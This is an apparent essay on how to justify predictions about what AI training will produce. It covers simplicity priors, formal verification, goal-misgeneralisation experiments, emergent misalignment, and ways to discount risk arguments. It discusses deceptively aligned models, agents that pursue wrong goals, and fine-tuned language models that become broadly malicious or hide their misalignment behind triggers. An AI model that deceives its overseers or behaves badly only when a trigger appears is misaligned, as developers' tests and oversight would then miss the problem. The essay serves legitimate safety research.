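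Ebtekar and colleagues have their own answer to the sceptic, which is to favour programs that are short for someone who already has all the information available to the predictor. They prove that another method can beat this one only to the extent that it already contains information about the data. The result is interesting as a foundation for induction, though some philosophers and computer scientists dispute that short programs deserve this status. But the result gives little support to any particular nudge, because the guarantee limits total error over all the data, which allows for one disastrous mistake, and because no computer can carry out the ideal method exactly.

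### Not training the system

If the premise that a rationale needs is too weak, perhaps nobody should train the system. Dalrymple and colleagues come close to this view when they argue that, above certain levels of risk or capability, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in safety. Under such a rule, developers could not defend a weak inductive-bias argument by pointing out that every rationale needs one, because no rationale is good enough if nobody can support a premise they all need.

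How strong the premise has to be depends on the stakes. Suppose a failure would be 10,000 times as bad as success would be good. Training the system is then worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about 1 in 10,000. An inductive bias that favors success by 9 to 1 leaves a 1 in 10 chance of failure, which is about 1,000 times too high. The same bias could be adequate for a system whose mistakes are easy to correct.

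Developers often have another reason to go ahead, since a less careful competitor might build the system anyway. This may justify accepting a risk, but it is not evidence that the risk is small. A developer who relies on it should still report a low credence that the model will be safe.

### Whether formal guarantees escape

Dalrymple and colleagues want to replace uncertain predictions about trained models with mathematical guarantees. Their approach, "guaranteed safe AI", has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't.

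The approach doesn't depend on how developers produced the AI. Suppose a deceptively aligned model writes a sorting program, and a verifier proves that the program sorts every list correctly. Users can then rely on the program's output without knowing anything about the model's goals.

Formally verified software does avoid dependence on inductive-bias arguments. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a research programme run by the British funding agency ARIA, cites seL4, a formally verified core for operating systems. Such verified components withstood sustained attacks in trials on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

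A chatbot that must never give harmful advice is a much harder case. Someone has to define harm, and if the definition is too complicated to write by hand, a neural network could learn it from examples. That network would have the same problem as the thneeb classifier, since many ideas of harm fit the examples but disagree on other cases. Developers could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful, but verifying this would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. A world model learned from data raises the same difficulty.

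Small errors in the world model can also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a proven guarantee holds in the real world with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. After 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37% for an error rate of 0.1% per step and about 99.9% for an error rate of one in a million.

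Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions that could be wrong, and that theirs makes its assumptions explicit. They add that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This second reply is not enough, because a dangerous AI might contain an accurate world model that people can neither extract nor audit. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves suspect that it may be impossible for a model of human behaviour to be both interpretable and highly accurate.

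Ammann acknowledges that as verification expands, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people have to check carefully. The programme also relies on AI systems for much of the work, and how much they can contribute still depends partly on how well alignment methods generalise. Its applications start with cybersecurity, where specifications are comparatively easy to write.

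Formal guarantees therefore avoid the indispensability argument for some programs, but for general-purpose systems they only shift where developers rely on inductive-bias arguments. This can still be worthwhile. Premises about how a processor carries out instructions have proved far more reliable than premises about a chatbot's goals, and a proof lets developers rely on the former wherever they can write the specification themselves. Where they need a trained network to recognise harm or honesty, they still have to ask what its training favoured.

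## What experiments show about predicting what training will produce

Experiments can partly show what a network's training favoured. Researchers can train the same network thousands of times and count how often each outcome occurs, which shows whether inductive biases are regular enough to support predictions. They can also predict what a new kind of training will produce, then check. A prediction made beforehand deserves much more credit than an explanation given afterwards, because someone who already knows the result can nearly always find a bias that accounts for it.

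### Comparing training with random sampling

Measuring a nudge in bits assumes that training behaves roughly like Bayes' rule. One could test this by repeatedly drawing a network's parameters at random, keeping only the draws that get every training example right, and comparing the resulting functions with those that gradient descent finds. Each function appears among the kept draws as often as Bayes' rule implies. If gradient descent finds the same functions in the same proportions, most of the bias must already be present in the untrained network.

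In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the networks that training produces with random networks that happen to fit the same data. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using 10,000 images. They repeated the training a million times from different random starting points and recorded how each trained network labelled the same 100 new images. Random networks almost never fit 10,000 images, so the researchers instead took a million samples from a Gaussian process, which approximates a very wide random network.

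There are $2^{100}$ ways to label 100 images as odd or even, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. A few tens of these labellings made up 90% of the results from training, and the same ones made up 90% of the results from random sampling. If all labellings were equally likely, a million training runs would almost certainly produce a million different ones. The two methods had 913 labellings in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random samples. For these shared labellings, the probabilities under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten.

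The agreement also held, sometimes more loosely, for convolutional networks classifying pictures of clothing, a network classifying film reviews, and several variants of gradient descent. The neural tangent kernel, a theory that looks closer to real training, did worse. It describes gradient descent in an infinitely wide network that takes infinitely small steps, and the labellings it produced covered only 65.8% of what the real training runs found. Mingard and colleagues called this surprising and suspected that the infinitely small steps were the cause.

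For the most common functions in this setup, Bayes' rule predicts the result of training with an error of about a factor of ten, or 3.3 bits. An error of this size matters only when the candidates are close in probability.

The experiment also shows that people can sometimes improve a network's inductive bias on purpose. Engineers add max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image, because they expect it to make networks better suited to images. When Mingard and colleagues added it to a network that classifies images of clothing, the average error fell from 2.25% to 1.96%. The most accurate labelling became more probable in the training runs and in the Bayesian estimate.

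The result is much weaker evidence about safety than it appears from these figures. Mingard and colleagues counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to the 100 test images, which came from the same collection as the training images. By that standard, a network that recognises colour and one that recognises shape are the same function if colour and shape agree in every test image. An honest model and a deceptive one that behaved well on all 100 inputs would also be the same function. The experiment supports Bayes' rule as a model of training, but it can't show how the prior divides its weight between models that differ only on unusual inputs.

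Repeated training runs also can't show much about rare results. A function with one chance in 100 million would probably not appear in a million runs. Mingard and colleagues could only conjecture that gradient descent follows the same pattern for functions with many errors, which are too rare to sample.

### Weakening the bias

Even if networks favour simple functions and generalise well, the preference for simplicity might not explain the generalisation. Testing this means changing the bias and checking whether generalisation changes too. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) does this with a task small enough to analyse almost completely. The input is seven yes-or-no values and the output is a single yes or no, so there are 128 possible inputs and $2^{128}$ possible functions. The networks were trained on 64 of the inputs and tested on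 the other 64.

They measured the complexity $K(f)$ of a function by writing out its 128 answers in a row and calculating how far the row could be compressed. They then sampled 100 million random networks to estimate how often an untrained network computes each function. With one type of network, they could control the strength of the bias by changing the spread of the random starting weights. A narrow spread gave a stronger preference for simple functions than a wide spread did.

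The researchers trained each version of the network from 1,000 starting points on several target functions. On the simple targets, the networks with the weaker bias made many more mistakes on the unseen inputs. On very complex targets, both versions did badly. A learner with no bias, which picked at random from the $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training data, did no better than chance on any target.

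The weaker bias was still enormous. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it made the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. This wasn't enough, because the number of functions grows as $2^K$. If each function has prior probability proportional to $2^{-\alpha K}$, then all the functions of complexity $K$ together have weight

$$P(K) \propto 2^{K} \times 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}.$$

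At $\alpha = 1$ the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity gets the same total weight. Measurements of the strongly biased networks came close to this. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the functions at one level of complexity have 1,024 times as much total weight as the functions 100 bits simpler.

Hubinger's argument that a short rule outweighs all the memorising programs combined depends on the same cancellation. His memorising programs take $2n$ bits, plus $m$ more to specify their answers on new inputs. With $\alpha = 0.9$, they together outweigh an $n$-bit rule once $m$ exceeds $9n$, which is 180 bits for a 20-bit rule. So to predict even whether a network will generalise, one needs to know how strongly training favours simple models relative to the number of competing models, not just that it favours them.

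Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the functions that gradient descent would find. They multiplied the prior they had measured in untrained networks by $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, the chance that a function with error rate $\varepsilon$ fits $m$ training examples. The predictions matched the main trends across different targets, different amounts of data and both strengths of bias. This is the best evidence that a measured inductive bias can predict the outcome of training.

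The strongly biased networks most often learned a function simpler than the target. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about something similar when the target is a complicated set of human values, although these networks had seen only half of the inputs and could fit those perfectly with an overly simple function.

It is unclear how far these results extend to large models. On standard image collections, a wider spread of starting weights again led to worse generalisation, but the networks were too big for the full calculation. Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training procedure adds to the initial simplicity bias. If so, sampling untrained networks would miss much of what matters in the systems people worry about.

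Another approach is to study networks simple enough to understand completely. *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) uses two-layer networks that each correspond to a logical formula, and traces in detail how the initial bias and the features learned in training lead to generalisation. However, the networks learned through a random search method, so the study is further from ordinary training.

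These experiments also measure a different kind of complexity from the one used in arguments about deception. Those arguments compare how many bits it takes to specify a goal inside the model, while Mingard and colleagues measured how compressible a function's outputs are. Two models that give the same outputs score the same on that measure, even if their goals differ. The results therefore support a preference for simple behaviour, but inferring a preference for simple goals requires a further premise about how networks produce behaviour.

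Measuring a prior does not justify it either. *Solomonoff induction* argues that the preference for simplicity in the Boolean work remains an assumption, so researchers should try to understand what such a prior assumes (*Solomonoff induction*, 2026). For a training rationale, that means finding out which models count as simple under the measured preference, and whether the wanted model is one of them.

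### Wrong goals that people saw coming

Networks trained on the same data often learn different functions. In the Boolean experiments, the 1,000 starting points led to many different answers on the unseen inputs. In the digit experiment, a typical network misclassified about two of the 100 test images, and the errors varied from run to run. These are small differences in individual answers. Someone writing a training rationale needs to know whether runs also differ in larger ways, such as which goal an agent pursues.

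In the best-known experiments on goals, the goals that agents learned mostly didn't vary with the random starting point of training. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents that ran to the end of the level and ignored a coin placed elsewhere, and they found the same wrong goals across several random starting points. A developer who disliked the result could not have fixed it just by training again.

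People had anticipated part of this. Hubinger had suggested the maze with cheese in a fixed place in 2020, and Barnett had suggested a game with keys and chests in 2019. An agent in Barnett's game earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so almost any key was worth having. Langosco and colleagues tested the agents in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless and collecting them delayed the reward.

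Someone who proposes such a game in advance understands well where training might go wrong, but has predicted only that a wrong goal is possible, not that training will produce it. Langosco and colleagues offer a more specific principle: agents tend to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the real goal, because the proxies use simpler features or provide more frequent feedback. Keys fit this description well. In CoinRun, though, the main evidence that "move right" is easier to learn than "get the coin" is that the agents learned it, so the principle is more an explanation of the result than a prediction of it.

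"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" reports that the researchers were somewhat surprised by how strongly the mouse favored the corner. It kept heading there even when the cheese was no longer always in that spot. The paper also found that CoinRun agents missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. Saying that the agents ignore the coin is therefore a slight exaggeration, and a developer who predicted a pure "move right" goal would also have been slightly wrong.

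Langosco and colleagues predicted the effect of adding varied examples more accurately. They expected agents to pursue the coin more often as the share of training levels with randomly placed coins increased, and a share of 2% made a large difference. Someone counting functions would have expected otherwise, since a vast number of strange rules fit those extra levels without leading to the coin anywhere else. Going to the coin is much simpler than nearly all of these rules, so a preference for simplicity explains why so few examples had a large effect.

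Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that letting an ideal adversary choose the training situations would prevent goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a wrong goal that worked in training. They then tested this in randomly generated grid worlds. Standard training on random levels produced agents with the wrong goal when levels that separated it from the intended goal were rare. The adversarial methods did better, and the more advanced ones did best, but they still failed in some cases because real adversaries don't always find the right levels.

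Here the prediction came before the experiment and led to a remedy that mostly worked. The remedy adds situations in which the wrong goal loses reward, so the prediction wasn't about inductive bias. The remedy's success gives no extra support to a rationale for cases where nobody can add such situations.

*CoinRun* (2023) reports a remedy that needs less information. Its agent trained first on ordinary levels, then without reward information on levels where the coin was away from the right-hand wall, and reportedly learned to go for the coin. The agent still had to encounter such levels, so the method would not help with a difference that first appears after release.

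### Predicting goals from training history

Most of these studies test whether an agent will learn the wrong goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict which goal an agent will learn, using only its training history. They trained 298 agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Many then had a second stage of training with a different object, and some also trained with an irrelevant object in the maze.

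Brown and Young then gave each agent a choice between two objects, running 100 mazes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. The objects included colours and shapes that no agent had trained to reach. The agents' preferences between these objects were mostly consistent, though nothing in training required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on three quarters of an agent's choices. For about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

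The preferences depended on the agent's whole history. A feature of the first goal stayed attractive after the second stage, even if the second goal lacked it. When both goals shared a feature, that feature became more attractive, and the agent developed a weaker preference for the second goal's new feature than it otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a simple model. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training on a goal raises that goal's total value to a fixed level $1/\tau$. If $w$ holds the agent's current state and $\phi$ lists the goal's features, training changes the state to

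$$w' = w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot Sw}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi \rVert^2}\, S^{\top}\phi.$$

The fraction depends on how much value the goal still lacks. The matrix $S$ describes how easily the network learns each feature and which features it confuses, so $Sw$ gives the value of each feature. Suppose the fixed level is 2, every value starts at zero, and the network learns all features equally easily without confusing them.

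| Training | Value of red | Value of black | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Black cross | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

In the third row, the black cross already has a value of 1 when the second stage begins, because the agent likes crosses. Training only has to add 1 more, which it divides between "black" and "cross". Red keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. If this agent is later offered a red ring and a black ring, it will choose the red one about 62% of the time, even though its most recent training rewarded black.

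The full model uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, whose networks each have 4.8 million parameters. Brown and Young fitted it to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict the preferences of agents with two. It predicted them better than every alternative they tried, including one that used only the latest stage. But a version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so the order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents.

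This is a stricter test than explaining a single surprising result, since the model was tested on agents it had not been fitted to. It is less strict than a prediction made from scratch, because Brown and Young designed the model to explain patterns they had already seen, including patterns in the two-stage agents. A new game would be a harder test. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once, with one architecture, and acknowledge that adding up feature values may not work for goals with a more complicated structure.

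Such findings do not always carry over from one game to another. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in an earlier maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials. Both teams used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm to train agents to navigate mazes from images, yet anyone who generalised from the earlier result would have predicted the later one wrongly.

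The difference may come from how the objects looked. In Brown and Young's mazes, crosses had the strongest influence on what agents pursued and black had the weakest, which fits the idea that networks rely on whichever feature has the stronger signal. But this explanation also came after the fact. To turn it into a prediction, someone would have to measure the strength of each feature in a new maze before training agents there.

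The lasting effect of early training is probably the most relevant finding for large models, because developers train them in several stages and intend some of the later ones to shape the models' values. If early preferences persist in large models too, good behaviour on the final training task would be weak evidence that the last stage had replaced them. Nobody can estimate the size of that effect from maze experiments, and a language model's goals may not divide neatly into features like "red" and "cross".

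### Misalignment that spread

*Emergent Misalignment*, first released by Betley and colleagues in 2025, reported that training a language model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misaligned much more broadly. Brown and Young list this work among findings of "unexpected and often concerning behaviours" in advanced AI systems.

The training examples don't determine which result to expect. After training on insecure code, a model could write bad code and otherwise stay as it was, or it could become generally malicious, and both would fit the new examples. Before the experiment, someone could reasonably have argued that training would favour the first, since leaving the rest of the model alone seems like the smaller change. After it, someone can argue just as easily that "be malicious" is simpler than "be malicious, but only when writing code". If a preference for simplicity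 can explain either result, it doesn't predict which one training will produce.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by training just nine rank-1 adapters, which are very small additions to the network that can each change its calculations along only one direction. They also found that different misaligned models represented misalignment in similar ways. Both findings suggest that broad misalignment is a fairly small and natural change for such a model, but by themselves they don't show that the narrow change would be harder to learn.

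Training may also reach the broad solution by accident, and a different route might lead to the narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such a route by varying the learning schedule for one narrow task. They found no strong example of a model that had learned the task equally well but was better aligned elsewhere. This suggests that the route makes little difference here, although a schedule they didn't try might still work.

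Zhang and colleagues found that the misalignment was broad but uneven, with much worse answers to some questions than to others. They could partly predict this pattern from the model's internal activity as it read each question before the narrow training. The training also shifted the model's internal activity in similar ways for the training prompts and the test questions. These shifts were more alike where the model already represented the prompts and questions similarly.

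Zhang and colleagues could measure similarity inside the model itself, which helps make "networks treat similar inputs similarly" a premise specific enough to use. Their method is still limited as a forecast, because they already knew that the misalignment would spread and were predicting only where it would appear. They also studied answers to questions, which may not show what a capable agent would do over a long task.

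In the insecure-code experiments, asking for insecure code in the training prompts prevents the wider misalignment, a technique researchers call inoculation prompting. The inductive-bias argument for it is that a model can fit these examples by simply following instructions, so training need not make it malicious. The persona theory of Marks and colleagues also explains the effect, but it appeared in 2026, after the original result. Explaining known results is some evidence for the theory, but correctly predicting the effect of untried requests would be stronger evidence.

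Developers can use the technique only for flaws they have noticed in their training data. They can ask for insecure code, for example, because they can recognise it. If a deceptively aligned model behaves perfectly in training, they have no bad behaviour to ask for.

In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues warn that common interventions against emergent misalignment can hide it behind triggers in the context. A treated model could answer ordinary test questions well and still behave badly when a trigger appears, so developers who tested it only on ordinary questions would wrongly conclude that the treatment had worked.

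## How to discount an argument that may itself be wrong

If someone writing a training rationale calculates a 1% chance that training will produce the unwanted model, that figure can be trusted only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Similarly, a low rate of bad answers to ordinary test questions is reassuring only if such questions would reveal the misalignment.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that takes this into account. Let $s$ be the probability that the argument is sound, $r_1$ the risk of failure if it is, and $r_0$ the risk if it isn't. The total risk is then

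$$R = s\,r_1 + (1-s)\,r_0.$$

The argument provides only $r_1$, the risk if the argument is sound. Someone still has to estimate how likely it is to be sound and how large the risk is if it isn't. Alexander (2010) draws the same distinction in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*.

In an invented example, the chance of failure is 1% if an argument is sound and 30% if it is unsound. The argument has a 70% chance of being sound, so the total risk is 9.7%, nearly ten times the 1% figure. The table shows how the total risk changes when one of the three inputs changes.

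| Change | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 30% | 9.7% |
| Argument's own figure falls to 0.1% | 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 30% | 9.1% |
| Argument's own figure falls to zero | 0.7 × 0% + 0.3 × 30% | 9.0% |
| Chance of soundness rises to 90% | 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% | 3.9% |
| Risk if unsound falls to 10% | 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% | 3.7% |

If the argument's own risk estimate were ten times lower, the overall risk would fall by only about 0.6 percentage points. Adding detail to the argument therefore helps very little while its soundness is in doubt. It would be more useful to check the premises, or to add a safeguard that limits the harm if they are false.

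The same doubt limits how many bits a nudge can be worth. If there is a 10% chance that the argument for a 20-bit nudge is unsound, and the odds between the models would then be even, the total risk is 5% instead of about one in a million. The nudge is then worth only 4.2 bits, and a 40-bit nudge with the same doubt would be worth no more.

An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so the risk that training produces the unwanted model isn't 100% when the argument fails. A reasonable starting point is the risk one would have estimated without the argument. For inductive-bias arguments this may be too low, because some mistakes reverse the conclusion. For example, if an author weighted simplicity against speed incorrectly, a claimed 10-bit advantage could be a 10-bit disadvantage, and training would almost certainly produce the unwanted model.

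Predictions of disaster need the same discount. If an argument puts the chance of deception at 99%, and we still assume a 70% chance that the argument is sound and a 30% chance of deception if it isn't, the total chance of deception is about 78%. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones.

The formula applies to what an argument implies, not to a person's overall credence. Carlsmith's 25% for scheming already includes his doubts, so discounting it again would count them twice. A reader who is unsure whether to trust Carlsmith or Belrose and Pope can still take a weighted average of their figures, ignoring the differences in what they measure. If the reader gives 80% weight to Belrose and Pope's 0.1% and 20% to Carlsmith's 25%, the result is about 5.1%. Nearly all of that comes from Carlsmith's figure, even though the reader thinks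 his view is probably wrong.

### How likely an argument is to be sound

Suppose a careful report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues assign a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate.

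The first of these numbers is based partly on how often journals retract papers. One study of biomedical research estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Arguments about what training favours often appear in essays and talks, and few have been tested in the systems that matter, so 99.9% confidence in one would be hard to defend.

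To make the estimate easier, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. All three can fail:

- Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which heats the Earth from within.
- The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the relevant theory, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7.
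- NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Hubinger's simplicity argument for deception can also be divided into a theory, a model and a calculation. The theory is that training favours networks with short descriptions. The model divides a network into a world model, an optimiser and a goal, and lists the kinds of goal to compare. The calculation adds up the bits needed to describe each kind. Suppose, for illustration, that the theory has an 80% chance of being adequate, the model has an 80% chance of being adequate if the theory is, and the calculation has a 99% chance of being correct. The argument then has about a 63% chance of being sound, and rechecking the arithmetic could raise that to 64% at most.

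Long arguments are particularly vulnerable to error. Before physicists started a heavy-ion collider at Brookhaven, one analysis put the chance of it producing a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that an error rate of only one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere.

The analysis did have a flaw. It relied on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or other bodies in space, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. An unsound argument can still have a correct conclusion, as this one did, so the formula needs a separate figure for the risk if the argument is unsound.

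A similar problem affects risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability of disaster below $10^{-40}$. The chance that such an estimate rests on a mistake is far greater than the probability it gives.

Past successes can help to estimate soundness, but fewer than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider a development method that has worked in all $n$ of its uses so far. Someone who started with no opinion about the method should expect it to work the next time with probability

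$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

Under Laplace's rule of succession, ten successes in a row give about a 92% chance that the next case will also succeed, and reaching 99% takes 98 successes. The same calculation could apply to a method for predicting what training will produce, but it requires the next case to resemble the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity even for ordinary software. Two sets of maze experiments gave conflicting results on whether agents care more about colour or shape, so a long record of correct predictions in mazes may be weak evidence that the method will work for a language model.

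### Adding a second argument

Independent arguments for the same conclusion can reduce the doubt considerably. The main safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider has three, and each later one covers some of the cases in which the earlier ones fail. The first is that any black holes would evaporate. The second is that if they didn't, they would still be unable to lose their electric charge. The third is that if they didn't evaporate and could lose their charge, they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see, unless they grew too slowly to matter.

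In the invented example, adding a second, independent argument that also has a 70% chance of being sound would reduce the chance that no argument is sound from 30% to 9%. If the risk is 1% when at least one argument is sound and 30% otherwise, the total risk falls from 9.7% to about 3.6%.

This calculation depends on the arguments failing independently. Littlewood and Strigini describe a related case in software engineering, where separate teams write versions of the same program in the hope that one version will mask another's mistakes. In experiments, this helped, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because inputs that are difficult for one team tend to be difficult for the others. Inductive-bias arguments are likely to have the same problem. The argument that training favors solutions with short descriptions looks different from the argument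 that it favors solutions produced by many parameter settings, but both fail if the result of training depends heavily on the route it takes.

### What passing tests can add

Tests are an obvious way to avoid relying on an argument. Suppose a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once in a million uses. The number of independent tests without a failure, $n$, must satisfy

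$$(1-10^{-6})^n \le 0.05,$$

which gives about three million. For short questions this may be affordable. If each test is a task that takes a week, it amounts to more than 57,000 years of running time, or 57 years with a thousand copies running at once. A single failure would mean that the developer needs still more tests.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion for software that runs continuously. For an observer with no useful prior knowledge, they calculate that the probability of a further $t$ hours without failure, after $t_0$ hours without one, is

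$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

So after 1,000 perfect hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000. Some aircraft systems are supposed to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This observer would have to watch the software run perfectly for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving it even odds of lasting another billion.

Prior knowledge can shorten the testing needed only if it is already very strong. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million. In one version of the calculation, the observer must have put that chance at 46% before the test. The test added only four percentage points, so the conclusion depended on whatever justified the original belief. In a training rationale, that justification is often an inductive-bias argument.

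Finding and fixing failures doesn't remove this limit. In data from one command-and-control system, total testing time was 22 times the program's estimated average time between failures at the 40th failure, and 70 times at the 130th. The most frequent faults tend to appear first, so the remaining ones take longer to find and removing them helps less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which only further testing can rule out. Retraining a model after a bad test result carries the same risk, since the new model may differ in unintended ways.

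Even three million passes don't change the odds between an honest model and a deceptive one that would also have passed. Tests can do more if they check the argument itself. Suppose the argument in the invented example predicts a result in a new training experiment, and that result has a 90% chance of appearing if the argument is sound and a 30% chance if it isn't. If the result appears, the probability that the argument is sound rises from 70% to 87.5%, and the total risk falls to about 4.6% if the other figures stay the same. That one experiment reduces the risk far more than a tenfold improvement in the argument's own figure did. Ord and colleagues likewise recommend checking an argument against smaller, more common events that it also predicts, having other people reproduce its calculations, and having a separate team try to show that the danger is real.

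### How much confidence the stakes demand

How much doubt is tolerable depends on what people would lose. Let $B$ be the benefit if the system works and $L$ the loss if it fails, both compared with not using it. Using the system is worthwhile on average only if $(1-p)B > pL$, which means that the chance of failure $p$ must satisfy

$$p < \frac{B}{B+L}.$$

This limit determines how confident we must be that an argument is sound. Suppose the risk is zero if the argument is sound and 30% if it isn't.

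| Loss compared with benefit | Highest acceptable risk | Required chance that the argument is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times as large | 10% | 67% |
| 99 times as large | 1% | 97% |
| 9,999 times as large | 0.01% | 99.97% |

The invented argument's total risk of 9.7% is just within the first limit but far above the second. Even if the argument's own 1% figure were reduced to zero, the total would still be 9%, which is too high for the second limit. Both limits also assume that only average gains and losses matter, so people who are averse to large losses would want a lower limit.

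Ord and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least 6.5 billion people, so a limit of 1,000 expected deaths requires a risk below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They stress that these numbers are illustrative, but they could find no plausible pair of probabilities that met the limit without substantial further argument. The calculation leaves out the loss of all future generations, and counting it would require an even lower risk.

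If the loss is large enough, the limit approaches zero and the formula stops being useful. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite, so even a negligible chance of one would dominate a standard risk assessment. They suggest a principle from British safety regulation, which requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a developer keeps reducing the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This makes a decision possible, but it could allow a 10% chance of catastrophe if every way of lowering it were expensive enough, so the developer still needs some upper limit on the risk.

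"Pascal's mugging" is the worry that tiny probabilities of huge losses would forbid everything. Ord and colleagues answer it with the example of dropping a pencil. No plausible mechanism connects dropping the pencil to the end of the world, and not dropping it seems equally likely to cause disaster, so the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny. This reply works for figures like Carlsmith's 25%, but someone who thinks the true figure is one in a billion would still need the pencil argument, or some other reason, to ignore the risk.

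A regulator can also cap how much confidence anyone may claim. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence for it seemed. Plants that needed a lower risk had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

### Confidence in safety cases

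A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate how much confidence such a case can support. They compare the problem to judging a weather forecaster. If the forecaster has been right 19 times in 20, that record is a reason to put 95% confidence in their claim that it will be sunny.

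Their example, from a hypothetical safety case about cyberattacks, is the claim that a developer can detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days, with one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for the shutdown. Each step needs evidence and an assumption that connects the evidence to the claim, such as that a shutdown drill resembled a real emergency. A final assumption is that no time passes between the steps. All seven of these components must hold.

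If the components are independent, their probabilities multiply, so seven components at 95% each give the whole argument about a 70% chance of being sound, the same as in the invented example. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 95% confidence in the whole argument requires about 99.3% confidence in each component, which they expect to be extremely difficult to achieve. A full safety case would have many more components.

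If an author splits one vague step into three precise ones, the confidence calculated by this method can fall even though the argument has improved. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the method, therefore allow people to adjust the figures upwards. They also say that the totals mean little in absolute terms and are better for comparing arguments or finding weak points. Barrett and colleagues agree that the process can improve a safety case even when the final number isn't reliable.

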